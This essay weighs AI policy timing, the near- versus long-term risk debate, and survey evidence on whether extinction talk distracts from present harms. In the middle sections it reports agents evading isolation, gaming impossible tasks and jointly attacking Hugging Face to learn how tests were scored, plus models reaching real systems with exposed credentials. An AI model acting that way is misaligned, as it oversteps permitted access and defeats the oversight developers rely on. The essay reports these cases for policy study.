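A government that treated the law as urgent could shorten this timetable, and one that lost its majority might never complete the steps after the second row. Suppose that a severe harm will first become possible in some year between 2028 and 2037, with each year equally likely. If the ministry starts in January 2027, there is a 30% chance that the harm becomes possible before the duties apply. If it starts two years later, the chance is 50%. If it waits until the harm is plainly possible, the country will then spend four years without the law.

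AI has been moving faster than this timetable. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reported that in one year language models had gone from failing at the most basic codebreaking to finding flaws that experts had missed for years. In June the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, had warned that AI would transform cyberattack and defence, and that "the timeline is not years, it is months" (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). More than 100 companies repeated the warning in August, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026). In November *Cyber chief* (2026), from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), forecast AI-powered attacks on the country's critical infrastructure within two years, a period that ends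 before parliament would pass the bill on the timetable above.

Preparation can shorten lead times. After their models found weaknesses in widely used encryption, Anthropic and OpenAI moved up the replacement of their own encryption from "several years out" to the first half of 2027. They could do so because the replacement already existed, as the US standards agency NIST had worked for nearly a decade on methods meant to withstand quantum computers.

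### From forecast to observation

Until 2026 the case for early action relied mostly on theory and laboratory tests. Uuk and colleagues assessed 19 of those studies for evidence of eight properties that could contribute to loss of control, such as strategic deception and self-preservation. They judged the evidence for loss of control "weakly plausible", a rating of the evidence's quality and direction rather than a probability. None of the studies transferred well to real-world use. The evidence on situational awareness, meaning a system's knowledge of what it is and its circumstances, was on balance against the concern. The first author works at the Future of Life Institute, which organised the 2023 pause letter, so hostility to concerns about severe AI risks doesn't explain the modest verdict.

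Their assessment covers systems only up to mid-2025. They also doubt that responsible researchers could ever get fully realistic evidence about the most dangerous abilities, since that would mean letting a system try them out in the world.

The break-in at Hugging Face was an unplanned test of this kind. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another managed to communicate, and that about 700 of them took part in the attack. Many had mistakenly been given impossible tasks and looked for ways to cheat. METR concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test was scored. They joined in even though they recognised that the attack was outside their assigned tasks.

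So agents can get round the barriers between them and cooperate in ways that their developer never authorised. Nothing in METR's account suggests that they wanted power for its own sake or that people could not have stopped them, and the activity died down as their runs ended. On the scale that Uuk and colleagues cite, this looks like deviation, or bounded loss of control at most. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that OpenAI later acknowledged it could have reacted sooner to prevent the hack, which suggests a slow human response more than agents that could not be stopped. METR's findings also have limits, because the investigators had so much evidence that they left much of the reading to AI agents they describe as often unreliable.

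Like OpenAI's models, those from Google, Anthropic and Meta reached real systems during security evaluations over the summer, in most cases by basic means such as reusing exposed credentials (Martin, 2026, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*).

The evidence on encryption concerns what attackers could do with AI. In July, Anthropic described an attack on HAWK, a proposed scheme for digital signatures, which let a computer check that a message or website is genuine. One researcher and the company's Claude Mythos Preview model developed the attack in about 60 hours, at a cost of about $100,000. It cut the expected work of recovering a secret key for the smallest version of HAWK from $2^{64}$ to $2^{38}$ steps, a factor of about 67 million. Larger versions remained impractical to attack, and nobody was using HAWK to protect anything. The model also sped up an attack on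 a weakened form of AES, the most widely used cipher of its type, but did not break the full version.

The December findings involved systems that people rely on more directly. In a joint statement with OpenAI, Anthropic (2026) disclosed that unreleased models at both companies had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies said the findings posed no immediate threat to the public, and the weaknesses don't affect NIST's new standards. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’*, took this as a strong sign that no cryptographic apocalypse is imminent. Still, AI can evidently find the kind of flaw that a mass attack would exploit. It is hard for outsiders to judge how serious these flaws are because the companies are, understandably, withholding the details.

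Criminals have been using much weaker tools. On 24 November the National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. In an attack on a healthcare organisation in Argentina, an AI agent given rudimentary instructions found and exploited a weakness in 90 minutes (Johnson, 2026, *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks*). But the Centre stressed that the weaknesses were old, that good security practice would prevent nearly everything it had seen, and that the tools gave a typical attacker "no new capability" (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*).

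The autumn attacks are therefore good evidence that harm can follow a warning quickly, but they are poor evidence about catastrophe. The Five Eyes warned in June and the rise had begun by September, which left no parliament enough time to write a law. It also isn't clear that the lack of a new AI law was the problem, since many of the victims needed to install updates.

### Aiming at the wrong thing

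Early rules depend on guesses about what the danger will look like. The computer scientist Michael Littman compared designing specific safeguards against superhuman AI to engineering airbags before anyone had thought of cars. Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy, who quote him, answer that AI is already in use, so innovation and safety can develop together. Their answer is partly right, but people can still misjudge what the next model will do.

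The autumn attacks support Littman's side. An analyst at the security company CrowdStrike said attackers were getting good results from older open models whose safeguards are easy to overcome. A law written in 2024 to control only the most advanced models would not have covered these older ones. Early laws can also be hard to undo. Price cites path dependence, meaning that today's technology choices restrict later ones, as a reason to consider the long term now. A badly aimed law can also restrict later choices.

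NIST's new encryption standards are a good counterexample. The agency began work on them because of quantum computers, though none can yet break today's encryption. AI found weaknesses in the old methods before quantum computers could break them, and the new standards turned out not to share those weaknesses. The cryptographer Matthew Green, quoted by Willison (2026), thought there could be no better time for AI to become good at codebreaking, since the world was already replacing its encryption. This was partly luck, but the programme also included years of public attempts to break each candidate, in which reviewers found that one of them, SIKE, could be broken in an hour on a laptop. Governments that can't predict a danger can still fund a search for weaknesses and a way to change the rules when it finds some.

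For loss of control, Uuk and colleagues similarly recommend sustained investment in the capacity to evaluate models, without short-term alarm and without taking resources from risks that have stronger evidence. Some of this work, such as testing whether a model can manipulate people or copy itself, is also relevant to criminal misuse.

### Fear and concentrated power

Governments have often been slow to give up powers they gained in emergencies, and extinction would be the largest emergency possible. Narayanan and Kapoor worry that officials who take even a 1% risk of extinction literally could calculate that draconian measures, such as stopping AI development, are justified. They hold that a liberal state shouldn't limit freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject.

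The handling of the cryptographic findings shows how hard this can be to avoid. Publishing the methods would help attackers, so two companies and the US government decided together what to disclose and when, and everyone else has to trust them. The secrecy is probably justified, but it leaves a few people with knowledge that affects anyone who uses a bank.

A law can limit this danger by letting courts and parliament review the powers it creates and by setting expiry dates for the strongest ones. Doing nothing also leaves power concentrated, but in AI companies. METR could investigate the Hugging Face attack because OpenAI invited it. OpenAI set the dates the inquiry covered and could remove non-public information from the report. METR stands by its conclusions but acknowledges that concern about discouraging companies from inviting outsiders affected some of its judgement calls in drafting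 and editing. Investigators with a legal right of access would not have had this concern because they would not have needed an invitation.

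## The case for one framework covering both

Investigators with a legal right of access could examine both a faulty welfare algorithm and an escaped AI agent. Overlaps like this have led some researchers to propose a single framework, with one set of laws, institutions or principles covering present harms, slow social effects and severe future risks. In India, CeRAI has called for a similarly holistic understanding of safety.

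Supporters of a single framework usually combine four claims: that some remedies work on both kinds of harm, that present harms can help cause catastrophes, that the two camps need each other's votes, and that concern about either kind of harm strengthens the case for regulating AI in general. Each claim needs its own evidence. For instance, even if deepfakes have no connection to nuclear war, people worried about one could still gain by voting with people worried about the other.

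### Remedies that serve both camps

Baum (2016) argued that nobody has to choose between near-term and long-term AI, because some actions address both. Baum later developed this into a proposal for reconciling presentists and futurists. If both groups support the same action, a government can take it without deciding which group is right.

Baum had three kinds of action in mind. The first is changing the norms of AI research so that more researchers care about how their work affects society. Such norms tend to last, and someone who learns to care about biased software today would probably still care when software is far more capable. The second is technical research on problems that arise at every level of ability, such as machines doing damage as a side effect of pursuing some other goal. A drone programmed to kill terrorists shouldn't also kill civilians, and a future superintelligence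 designed to trade shares shouldn't attack people. The third is policy, because work on near-term rules teaches legal scholars how AI works and brings technical experts into government, where they will still be useful when the systems change.

Baum also suggested a different division, between "societalists", who want AI developed for society's benefit, and "intellectualists", who pursue it for its own sake. On this view, presentists and futurists both oppose indifference to AI's consequences.

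*Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI*, by Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh, argues that people focused on near-term and long-term concerns can use each other's work. Policies and collaborations started now could shape long-term outcomes, and people working on current problems could benefit from the forecasting and contingency planning done by those focused on the long term.

All this shows that some shared projects exist, but not that they should come first. Suppose a ministry can pay for two projects. Each camp values its own favourite project at $f$, values the other camp's favourite at nothing, and values any shared project at $s$. If the ministry pays for two shared projects, each camp gets $2s$. If it pays for one favourite each, each camp gets $f$. Both camps therefore prefer the shared projects only when

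$$2s > f.$$

Each camp has to think that a shared project does more than half as much good as the project it prefers. A testing laboratory that helped welfare claimants only 40% as much as a right of appeal would fail this condition, even though it helped everyone a little.

Some shared remedies also only postpone the dispute. Baum mentions a proposal to word laws generally enough to survive changes in technology, for example by requiring developers to choose the design more beneficial to society. A court would then have to decide what "beneficial" means, and the two camps would disagree about that.

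Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh provide some evidence on whether researchers have taken up Baum's suggestion of joint technical work. They found 59 papers that seriously connected AI safety with AI ethics. None addressed robustness (keeping a system reliable when it receives unusual or hostile inputs), compared with about 20% of the papers that ignored the other field. The 59 papers were mostly about values, such as whose preferences a model should follow. Perhaps researchers have missed an opportunity, or perhaps a more robust system helps both camps anyway and engineers see no need to write about the connection.

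### How present harms could lead to catastrophe

A stronger argument for a single framework is that the harms AI causes today could contribute to a later catastrophe. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen, 2022) describes how this might happen even without AI more capable than the systems of the time. The paper uses the philosopher Toby Ord's idea of a risk factor, which might not destroy humanity itself but makes an existential catastrophe more likely or makes people less able to respond to one. War between great powers is the usual example, because it could push governments into using nuclear weapons or developing new biological ones.

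Their main pathways are these:

| What AI does | What this could cause | Catastrophe it could make more likely |
|---|---|---|
| Increases rivalry between states | An arms race, less cooperation, less care over safety, possibly a great-power war | Nuclear war, engineered pandemics, loss of control of advanced AI |
| Makes technology companies more powerful relative to states | More effective lobbying and weaker political decisions | Any catastrophe that needs a competent government response |
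| Makes mass surveillance cheap | Governments gain knowledge of, and power over, their citizens | A repressive regime that nobody can remove |
| Distorts the information people receive | Polarisation, false beliefs and distrust | Pandemics and climate change, because people respond to them badly |
| Changes the balance between cyberattack and defence | More tension between states | Nuclear or biological war |
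| Helps people design molecules | Malicious groups make dangerous pathogens more easily | Engineered pandemics |
| Uses energy in training | Carbon emissions | Climate change |

The information pathway has the most steps. Social media companies use AI to choose posts that hold people's attention, and posts that make people angry do this well. Users gather in like-minded groups and see less that contradicts them. Deepfakes make false evidence convincing and let liars dismiss true evidence as fake (the "liar's dividend"). When a pandemic arrives, fewer people trust advice about masks, quarantine or vaccines, and the disease spreads further.

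For companies, Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen cite a February 2021 dispute in Australia. The government proposed to make platforms pay for the news they carried, and Facebook restricted Australian news outlets on its site until the two sides reached an agreement. Surveillance could lead to catastrophe by a different route, through a permanent worldwide tyranny, which would count as an existential catastrophe even if nobody died.

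The early steps in these pathways are much better supported than the later ones. Misinformation did spread during the COVID-19 pandemic, and Facebook did pressure a government. But a worse pandemic is still far less severe than one that ends civilisation. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen think rivalry between states may matter most, because it connects to five of the six catastrophes in their diagram, but they admit that conclusions of this kind are "speculative at best". The number of connections doesn't measure how strong each one is. They also leave out most of the ways AI might reduce existential risk, so their argument can't show that AI increases existential risk overall.

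A little probability theory shows what is missing. If AI affects a catastrophe only through one risk factor, the probability it adds is

$$\Delta P(C) = \Delta P(F) \times \left[P(C \mid F) - P(C \mid \text{not } F)\right],$$

where $F$ is the risk factor and $C$ is the catastrophe. Nobody knows these quantities, but suppose AI raises the chance of a great-power war from 5% to 6%, and such a war would raise the chance of human extinction by three percentage points. AI then adds 0.01 × 0.03, or 3 chances in 10,000. With 8 billion people alive, this is an expected loss of 2.4 million lives, so a weak link can still matter a great deal. However, AI accounts for only one-sixth of the chance of war in this example. A government that wanted to prevent extinction by this route might do more good with an arms-control treaty than with an AI law.

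### Sudden and gradual catastrophes

Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, goes further and treats the build-up of social harms as a type of existential risk. In a "decisive" catastrophe, a very powerful AI system abruptly ends humanity or permanently cripples it. The standard thought experiment is a superintelligence told to make as many paperclips as possible, which gets rid of people because they might switch it off. In an "accumulative" catastrophe, many smaller disruptions gradually weaken society until some event triggers an irreversible collapse.

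Kasirzadeh illustrates the accumulative type with a scenario set in 2040. Deepfakes have made public debate almost impossible, governments watch everyone, and automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. Then an AI-driven cyberattack shuts down power grids on three continents. Markets crash, and people who no longer trust any source of information riot instead of cooperating. Governments are too busy with their own crises to help each other, and regional conflicts grow into wars.

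This scenario connects the two meanings of "long-term" because slow social effects, such as unemployment and loss of trust, become part of a severe future risk. These effects can also do lasting damage without a dramatic collapse. The Trust & Technology Initiative's *Why the AI impacts ecosystem must move beyond ‘near-term’ and ‘long-term’* describes how biased algorithms, unemployment and the growing power of technology companies could combine to lock in much more extreme global inequality.

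One objection is that past civilisations have collapsed without humanity dying out. Kasirzadeh replies that the modern world is far more interconnected, and points to how fast COVID-19 disrupted economies and supply chains everywhere. The pandemic shows that shocks spread quickly, but societies recovered from most of that disruption, so it is poor evidence for the part of the claim that needs most support, that a collapse would be permanent.

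The scenario is also a weak example of Kasirzadeh's general argument that a modest disturbance could bring down an already fragile society. An attack on the grids of three continents is not modest, and it would be a disaster in a healthy society too. The scenario does make it plausible that distrust and poverty would make recovery harder, which is a good reason for people who fear mass attacks to care about both.

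Kasirzadeh accepts that the gradual type is hard to model and suggests computer simulations to test it. Until someone does this convincingly, a government has reason to monitor how AI harms combine, but not to treat every harm, such as a biased hiring tool, as a step towards extinction.

### Agreeing on a measure for different reasons

Political cooperation doesn't require a causal link. In *Bridging the Gap*, Stix and Maas propose that the two camps make "incompletely theorized agreements". The legal scholar Cass Sunstein introduced the term in the 1990s to describe how people can agree on a result without agreeing on the theory behind it. Two judges might both rule that the police may not search a man's phone without a warrant, one because she thinks privacy is a basic right and the other because he fears what officials do with unchecked power.

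Stix and Maas think such agreements make sense when the underlying disagreement is unlikely to be resolved soon and both sides want to solve an urgent practical problem. They credit this kind of agreement with making the Universal Declaration of Human Rights possible. The idea resembles John Rawls's "overlapping consensus", in which people with incompatible moral outlooks accept the same principles of justice.

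For example, suppose a parliament has 100 members and a bill needs 51 votes. Thirty members care mainly about present harms, 25 care mainly about severe future risks, and the other 45 vote against any new AI law. A right to appeal automated decisions gets 30 votes and compulsory testing of powerful models gets 25, so both fail. But a duty to report serious AI incidents passes with 55 votes, because the first group wants to know when algorithms hurt people and the second wants early warning of systems that escape control.

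Both groups want the reporting duty itself, so neither has to trust the other to keep a promise. Vote trading would require that trust, because the 30 would vote for testing they don't want in return for the 25 supporting a right of appeal.

The coalition can still split over details. The 30 may want a public register that covers welfare offices, while the 25 may want confidential reports about only the most powerful models. If five members leave over an amendment, the bill fails. Stix and Maas call such agreements potentially brittle. They also warn that a quick agreement can cut short discussions that would have led both sides to a better policy, and that people may agree only on something vague, such as "responsible AI development". They therefore want agreements on specific measures, such as a certification scheme with named safety tests.

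The suggested areas include the military use of AI, disinformation, norms for publishing research that criminals could misuse, and limits on surveillance. Surveillance is perhaps the clearest case. People concerned about present harms object to the loss of privacy, and some people concerned about the far future fear that one generation could use surveillance to impose its values on all later ones.

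Their historical evidence is weaker. They argue that a public feud in 2003 made political support for responsible nanotechnology development less likely, and that scientists who united against anti-missile systems helped bring about a 1972 arms-control treaty. These three or four selected cases illustrate the idea well but can't show how often unity succeeds. The July 2026 letter to Congress is at least a recent sign that such coalitions can form, since civil rights and consumer groups signed it alongside the Future of Life Institute, but they agreed on a request, which is much easier than agreeing on the text of a law.

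### Each risk as a reason to regulate

In *The False Choice in the Debate Over Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (Lawfare, 2024), Tokson, Arbel and Lin argue that recognising either kind of risk strengthens the case for what they call systemic regulation. This means oversight at every major stage, from a model's design and training to its release and later modification.

Supporters of a single framework make both legal and political arguments. Once a law on present harms exists, lawmakers can amend it later, which is easier than writing a new one. If the government already screens models for discrimination before release, it also has a better chance of noticing a dangerous model. Politically, fear of catastrophe brings attention, money and the support of people who wouldn't normally be concerned about privacy or discrimination.

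Red-teaming, or deliberately trying to make a model misbehave, can help address both short-term and long-term harms. Testers can check whether the model produces abusive text and, in the same exercise, learn how easily people can manipulate it and how much dangerous information it contains. Making companies liable for the harm their systems do could also encourage careful testing in general.

The legal argument is plausible but depends on what kind of agency the first law creates. An agency with engineers and the power to demand information could take on new dangers fairly easily, but one staffed to handle complaints from loan applicants couldn't, and its existence might persuade legislators that they had already dealt with AI.

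The political argument includes a prediction about attention that experiments can test. Tokson and colleagues write that there is "little reason to think" that addressing one category of risk will interfere with addressing others. They offer no data for this and rely mainly on the point that the same measures can serve several purposes.

One of their own examples also shows where the camps can conflict. They suggest that laws on immediate harms might deter open-source AI, which is hard to regulate, and they count this as a benefit. Many people concerned about present harms would disagree because open models, though they can be misused, let universities and small firms work without depending on a few large companies. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh identify openness as an area where researchers worried about misuse and those worried about corporate power still need to work out technical answers together.

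### Putting both risks on one chart

The proposals so far mostly avoid the dispute. In *Resolving the battle of short- vs. long-term AI risks*, Sætra and Danaher (2023) try to make it more productive by borrowing methods that companies use to manage risk. Companies chart each risk by its likelihood and impact. In Sætra and Danaher's illustration, human extinction from runaway AI has low likelihood and very high impact, while bias is extremely likely but has a lower overall impact.

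The company then decides whether to tolerate each risk, reduce it, transfer it to someone else or stop the activity that causes it. Its effort should be proportionate to the risk, and its responses should fit together. A chemical firm, for example, can prevent spills this year while it prepares for long-term changes that threaten its whole business. Similarly, a government might acknowledge extinction risk and tolerate it for now while it acts to reduce bias, or find that it has enough resources to address both.

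People who use a chart like this have to state what they believe. Someone who calls extinction risk a distraction, for example, has to say whether the reason is low likelihood, low impact or something else. People still have to estimate how likely extinction is without the chart's help, and their estimates differ by a factor of a hundred or more. They also have to judge how many wrongful welfare decisions are as bad as a small chance of disaster.

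A company's owners pay for both a spill and a business failure, so the board can balance one against the other on their behalf. The comparison with a country also leaves out that biased software may harm one group while benefiting another, and charting the harms cannot make that trade acceptable to both.

Sætra and Danaher separate the evaluation of a risk from the politics of discussing it, and recognise that some of the dispute isn't about likelihood. The linguist Emily Bender, whom they cite, says people focused on existential risk are "not natural allies" of those working on current harms, because they are powerful newcomers who ignored the earlier work. Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres connect longtermism to eugenics. Better estimates won't change the minds of critics who object to the other side's values and power, and Sætra and Danaher concede that agreeing on a chart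 is unlikely to appeal to these critics. They see a slim chance of a temporary truce over specific measures, such as audits of algorithms.

### Attempts to unite the research fields

*Studying People to Study AI* (2026) notes that researchers in AI safety and AI ethics have recently made more effort to cooperate, and it traces both fields to older work on the ethics of technology and on safety engineering. The two fields now share a professional body, the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI.

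Roytburg and Miller make the most ambitious case for integration. They argue that a truly safe system must be just, and that a just system must be robust and controllable. The first claim is doubtful. A surveillance system could be reliable and fully under its operators' control, yet unjust because they use it to persecute a minority. Defining safety as control leaves open who has the control, which is often what people in AI ethics are asking about.

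Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh are more modest and recommend joint work on particular problems, without merging the communities or their philosophies. One is whether a test measures what it is supposed to, which matters equally for a fairness score and a danger score. Another is how large numbers of AI systems behave together. In a collection of papers that ended in July 2025, only six of the 163 that engaged with the other field in some way discussed this. A year later OpenAI's agents cooperated to attack Hugging Face, so the subject deserved more attention than it got.

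### Conflicts over money and values

The main danger of a single framework is that it can hide conflicts, some of them technical, that a legislature ought to see. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh cite evidence that methods for reducing abusive language can bias a model against marginalised groups, and a proof that training a system to be both private and robust is harder than achieving either alone. A law that only required AI to be "safe, fair and private" would leave engineers to choose which goal to sacrifice.

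Roytburg and Miller describe the familiar complaint that work on existential risk takes resources from work on present harms, and the complaint from the other side that calls for justice are often too vague for an engineer to carry out. A joint programme would still have to divide its budget between existential risk and present harms. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh think funding may be one of the main causes of open hostility, but their study did not examine it.

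The best reply is that people can cooperate without pretending to agree. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh use the term "critical bridging" for recording disagreements while working together where possible. They want researchers to distinguish disputes about facts from conflicts over values, so that a joint project doesn't produce "false consensus". A parliamentary committee could do something similar by publishing which members support a measure and why. This would take longer than a joint statement, but it would show which amendments were likely to break the coalition.

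### Who would set the agenda

Critics of existential-risk research have reason to fear that the better-funded side would dominate a joint effort. If the framework were built on the calculations that Loi and colleagues reject, in which extinction outweighs everything else, it would include present harms in name only. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh also warn that people may mention the other side's concerns as cover without changing what they do.

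Their data give both sides some grounds for suspicion. About 40% of safety papers referred to ethics and 25% of ethics papers referred to safety, but most of these references were superficial. Among papers that referred to the other field, ethics papers were about six times as likely as safety papers to attack it. These figures are approximate because they rely on a language model's sorting. When the researchers checked a sample, their own scores agreed only moderately with the model's until they had read its explanations and revised some of their scores.

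Cooperation also depends on a few people. Roytburg and Miller found that 5% of papers accounted for more than 85% of the links between the fields. When they removed the 400 best-connected authors from the network, the share of collaborations that stayed within one field rose from 83.1% to 90.7%. If a government consults only the few researchers who work in both fields, those researchers will strongly influence what the government thinks each side wants.

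In the imaginary parliament, bargaining power can matter more than good intentions. Suppose 26 of the 45 other members decide that testing powerful models is a matter of national security. The 25 who care about future risks can then pass their bill without the 30 who care about present harms, and have little reason to offer them anything. If deepfakes instead become an election issue and 21 of the 45 come to support a bill on present harms, the 30 can pass it without the 25.

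Either group can protect itself by asking for guarantees while the other still needs its votes. The guarantees could include a separate budget for each kind of harm, or seats on the regulator's board for people affected by automated decisions. Baum advises emphasising near-term AI because policymakers are more interested in it, but this could make work on severe future risks an afterthought.

### One cause, different policies

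Even proof that short-term harms cause long-term ones wouldn't show that one policy suits both. Deepfake fraud might reduce public trust, and low trust might make a pandemic worse. Requiring banks to refund fraud victims would help the victims a great deal but do little to make people believe health officials. A government worried about a pandemic would do better to stockpile vaccines.

Kasirzadeh argues for unifying the two kinds of risk but recommends treating them differently. For decisive risks, Kasirzadeh recommends central control similar to nuclear non-proliferation rules, with international monitoring of advanced AI and emergency plans. For accumulative risks, Kasirzadeh recommends many bodies that each watch one sector and share what they find, as financial regulators do when they look for dangers to the whole banking system. A tiered framework would combine the two approaches.

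This design is sensible, but it is a single framework only in a loose sense, because its parts are connected mostly by shared information. A health regulator that sees one hospital's AI system fail may think the fault is local, while a central office that receives similar reports from banks and power companies could recognise a weakness in a model they all use. Sharing these reports doesn't require hospitals and AI developers to have the same legal duties, or even to be covered by the same act of parliament. If everything were in one bill, a dispute over testing powerful models could delay a right of appeal that already had enough votes to pass.

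## Whether attention to one kind of harm takes it from the other

A delayed bill is a small example of a wider worry that critics call distraction. Parliaments, newspapers and funders have limited time and money, so what they spend on severe future risks may reduce what they spend on present harms. The Nature editorial assumed in 2023 that this happens, and Tokson and colleagues saw little reason to believe it a year later, but neither tested it.

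The essay in Noema warned that a focus on extinction could distract "regulators, the public and other AI researchers". The claim about each group needs its own evidence. Surveys can show whether people worry less about deepfakes after reading about extinction. Publication counts and grants can show whether work on bias shrinks. Government agendas and the laws that pass can show whether regulators are distracted. Voters could worry about deepfakes as much as ever while a committee spends all its hearings on superintelligence. People who fear severe future risks can also argue that a focus on present harms distracts each of these groups.

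Even when attention is limited, attention to one AI harm doesn't necessarily reduce attention to others, because the total time spent on AI can grow. Suppose a committee spends 100 hours a year on AI, 10 of them on severe future risks, and the next year severe risks take up 30% of its AI time. If the total is still 100 hours, the time for other AI harms drops from 90 hours to 70. But if alarm about extinction leads the committee to spend 129 hours on AI, the same 30% share leaves about 90 hours for other harms. The extra 29 hours then come from another subject, such as fisheries, rather than from other AI harms.

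*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) considers the claim that talk of existential risk increases hype and investment in AI, and so distracts from present harms. A simpler explanation for the timing is that ChatGPT attracted the investment, and rapid development then made people worry about existential risk. Even if the talk did attract money, that wouldn't show that the money drew attention away from present harms.

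### What frightening headlines do to other worries

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) provides the best test of the claim about the public. Hoes and Gilardi registered their hypotheses, then ran three online experiments with 10,800 people in the first half of 2024. One group read five news headlines, with opening text, about existential risks from AI. A second group read about immediate harms, a third about benefits, and a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the New York Times to keep the quality of writing similar across topics.

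If attention to extinction distracts from immediate harms, people who have just read about extinction should rate those harms lower than the control group does. The table shows the effects that Hoes and Gilardi report. The last column gives p-values corrected for the number of hypotheses, and researchers usually count a value below 0.05 as statistically significant.

| What participants rated about immediate harms | Study | Effect of existential headlines | Corrected P-value |
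|---|---|---|---|
| Whether AI can cause them (1 to 5) | 1: 3,000 Americans | +0.18 | Below 0.01 |
| Whether AI can cause them (1 to 5) | 3: 4,800 Americans | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Whether AI can cause them (1 to 10) | 3 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| How large the impact would be (1 to 10) | 2: 1,500 Americans, 1,500 Britons | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| How large the impact would be (1 to 10) | 3 | +0.11 | 0.67 |
| How likely they are within ten years (1 to 10) | 2 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
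| How likely they are within ten years (1 to 10) | 3 | +0.07 | 0.71 |

Six of the seven estimates point towards more concern about immediate harms, but only one of them is clearly different from zero. The exception is a drop of 0.42 points in Study 2, which just misses statistical significance. The drop may be a fluke, since the larger third study didn't reproduce it. But Study 2 was also the only one with British participants, so the effect could be confined to Britain.

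The headlines raised participants' belief that AI could cause existential harms by 0.28 points on the five-point scale in the first study and by 0.25 in the third. So the lack of distraction wasn't because participants ignored the headlines.

A more serious limitation is that participants rated each harm on its own scale. Someone can give both bias and extinction a 9, but a legislature has to choose which bills to debate. Hoes and Gilardi also asked some participants to rank harms, but they used the ratings to test for distraction. Another limitation is that five headlines are a much weaker influence than years of news coverage.

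In a University of Zurich news release, Hoes summarized the result as showing that discussion of long-term risks doesn't "automatically" come at the expense of alertness to present problems. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, a post on the forum LessWrong, went further and called the distraction claim untrue, which is too strong. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) interprets the result better, as evidence against distraction in individuals that leaves open what happens to institutional agendas, funding and regulators' attention.

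The experiments could also have tested the reverse effect, since one group read only about immediate harms, but the regressions in the article all concern the existential headlines. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) offer some indirect evidence in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, where they argue that campaigns about extinction haven't produced lasting public engagement. They tested messages on 1,063 people and conclude that concern about AI rises when the subject is closer to home, such as jobs, relationships or mental health. If they are right, talking about present harms and slow social effects might bring a larger audience to severe risks. But they didn't measure whether people who become concerned about one harm then care less about others.

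### Worry has grown in both directions

Polls cover longer periods than experiments, but they can't isolate a cause. In the United States, fear of extinction and fear of other AI harms have both grown. If people had a fixed amount of worry, more of the first should mean less of the second. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that the share of liberals concerned about AI ending humanity rose from 42% in 2023 to 61% in 2026, while the share of conservatives barely changed, from 45% to 44%. Research!America's *As AI becomes mainstream public opinion shifts* reports that agreement that AI brings significant risks "such as job loss, loss of privacy, or data abuse" rose from about 33% in 2020 to 49% in 2026.

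Pew Research Center surveys show a similar rise in general unease. TechSpot's *Pew survey* (2026) reported that 52% of American adults in June 2026 were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life, up from 37% in 2021, and that 71% expected it to reduce the number of jobs. These trends are hard to reconcile with a large distraction effect. A small effect could still be hidden, because AI spread so quickly over the same years that every kind of worry grew.

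Many Americans also still see present harms from AI. In a Fox News poll described in *Voters see AI as a risk to privacy and paychecks* (Balara, 2026), 63% of voters thought AI hurt privacy and 13% thought it helped. In September 2026, *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (Quinnipiac University Poll, 2026) found 73% of respondents concerned about a potential threat to human survival. The computer scientist commenting on the results for Quinnipiac said Americans were much more worried about people using AI to harm others.

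People can worry about a harm without making it a political priority, however. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, reports a survey of 3,008 registered voters from May and June 2026. While 27% thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, only 6% named AI as one of their two most important issues. A quarter of all voters expected extinction but didn't put AI in their top two, which leaves about 2% who expected extinction and did. That is roughly 7% of those who expected extinction, compared with 5% or 6% of everyone else. Given rounding, the two groups are about equally likely to treat AI as a priority. Fear of extinction is unlikely to have drawn much of these voters' political attention away from other harms, because so few of those who expected extinction treated AI as a priority.

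News coverage is another way that attention to one kind of AI harm could displace attention to another. In *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media*, Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025) used a language model to classify 12,385 articles reporting negative effects of AI, published in six countries between January 2022 and October 2024. In American outlets, 37.3% of the articles covered social, economic and environmental harms, and 31.1% covered deliberate misuse. Only 20.0% covered failures and limits of AI systems, a category that includes both loss of control and ordinary unreliability. So catastrophe didn't dominate this coverage, even though the period included the open letters of 2023. Detecting displacement, though, would require tracking the shares month by month to see which fell when coverage of extinction rose.

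### Researchers and their funders

Using keywords, Roytburg and Miller classified 2,874 of 6,442 papers as purely about AI safety, 2,959 as purely about AI ethics, and 609 as a mix of the two. These counts don't show that either field takes attention from the other.

Safety and ethics papers together made up about 6% of the 102,329 papers published at the twelve conferences. Either field could double in size without drawing researchers from the other, by recruiting from the fields that produced the remaining 94%.

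The separation between the fields is also somewhat reassuring, because if few people work across the boundary, safety research probably isn't growing mainly by hiring established ethics researchers. But a generous grant can still influence which field doctoral students enter in the first place. We can't tell from equal totals how much larger the ethics literature would have been without money for safety.

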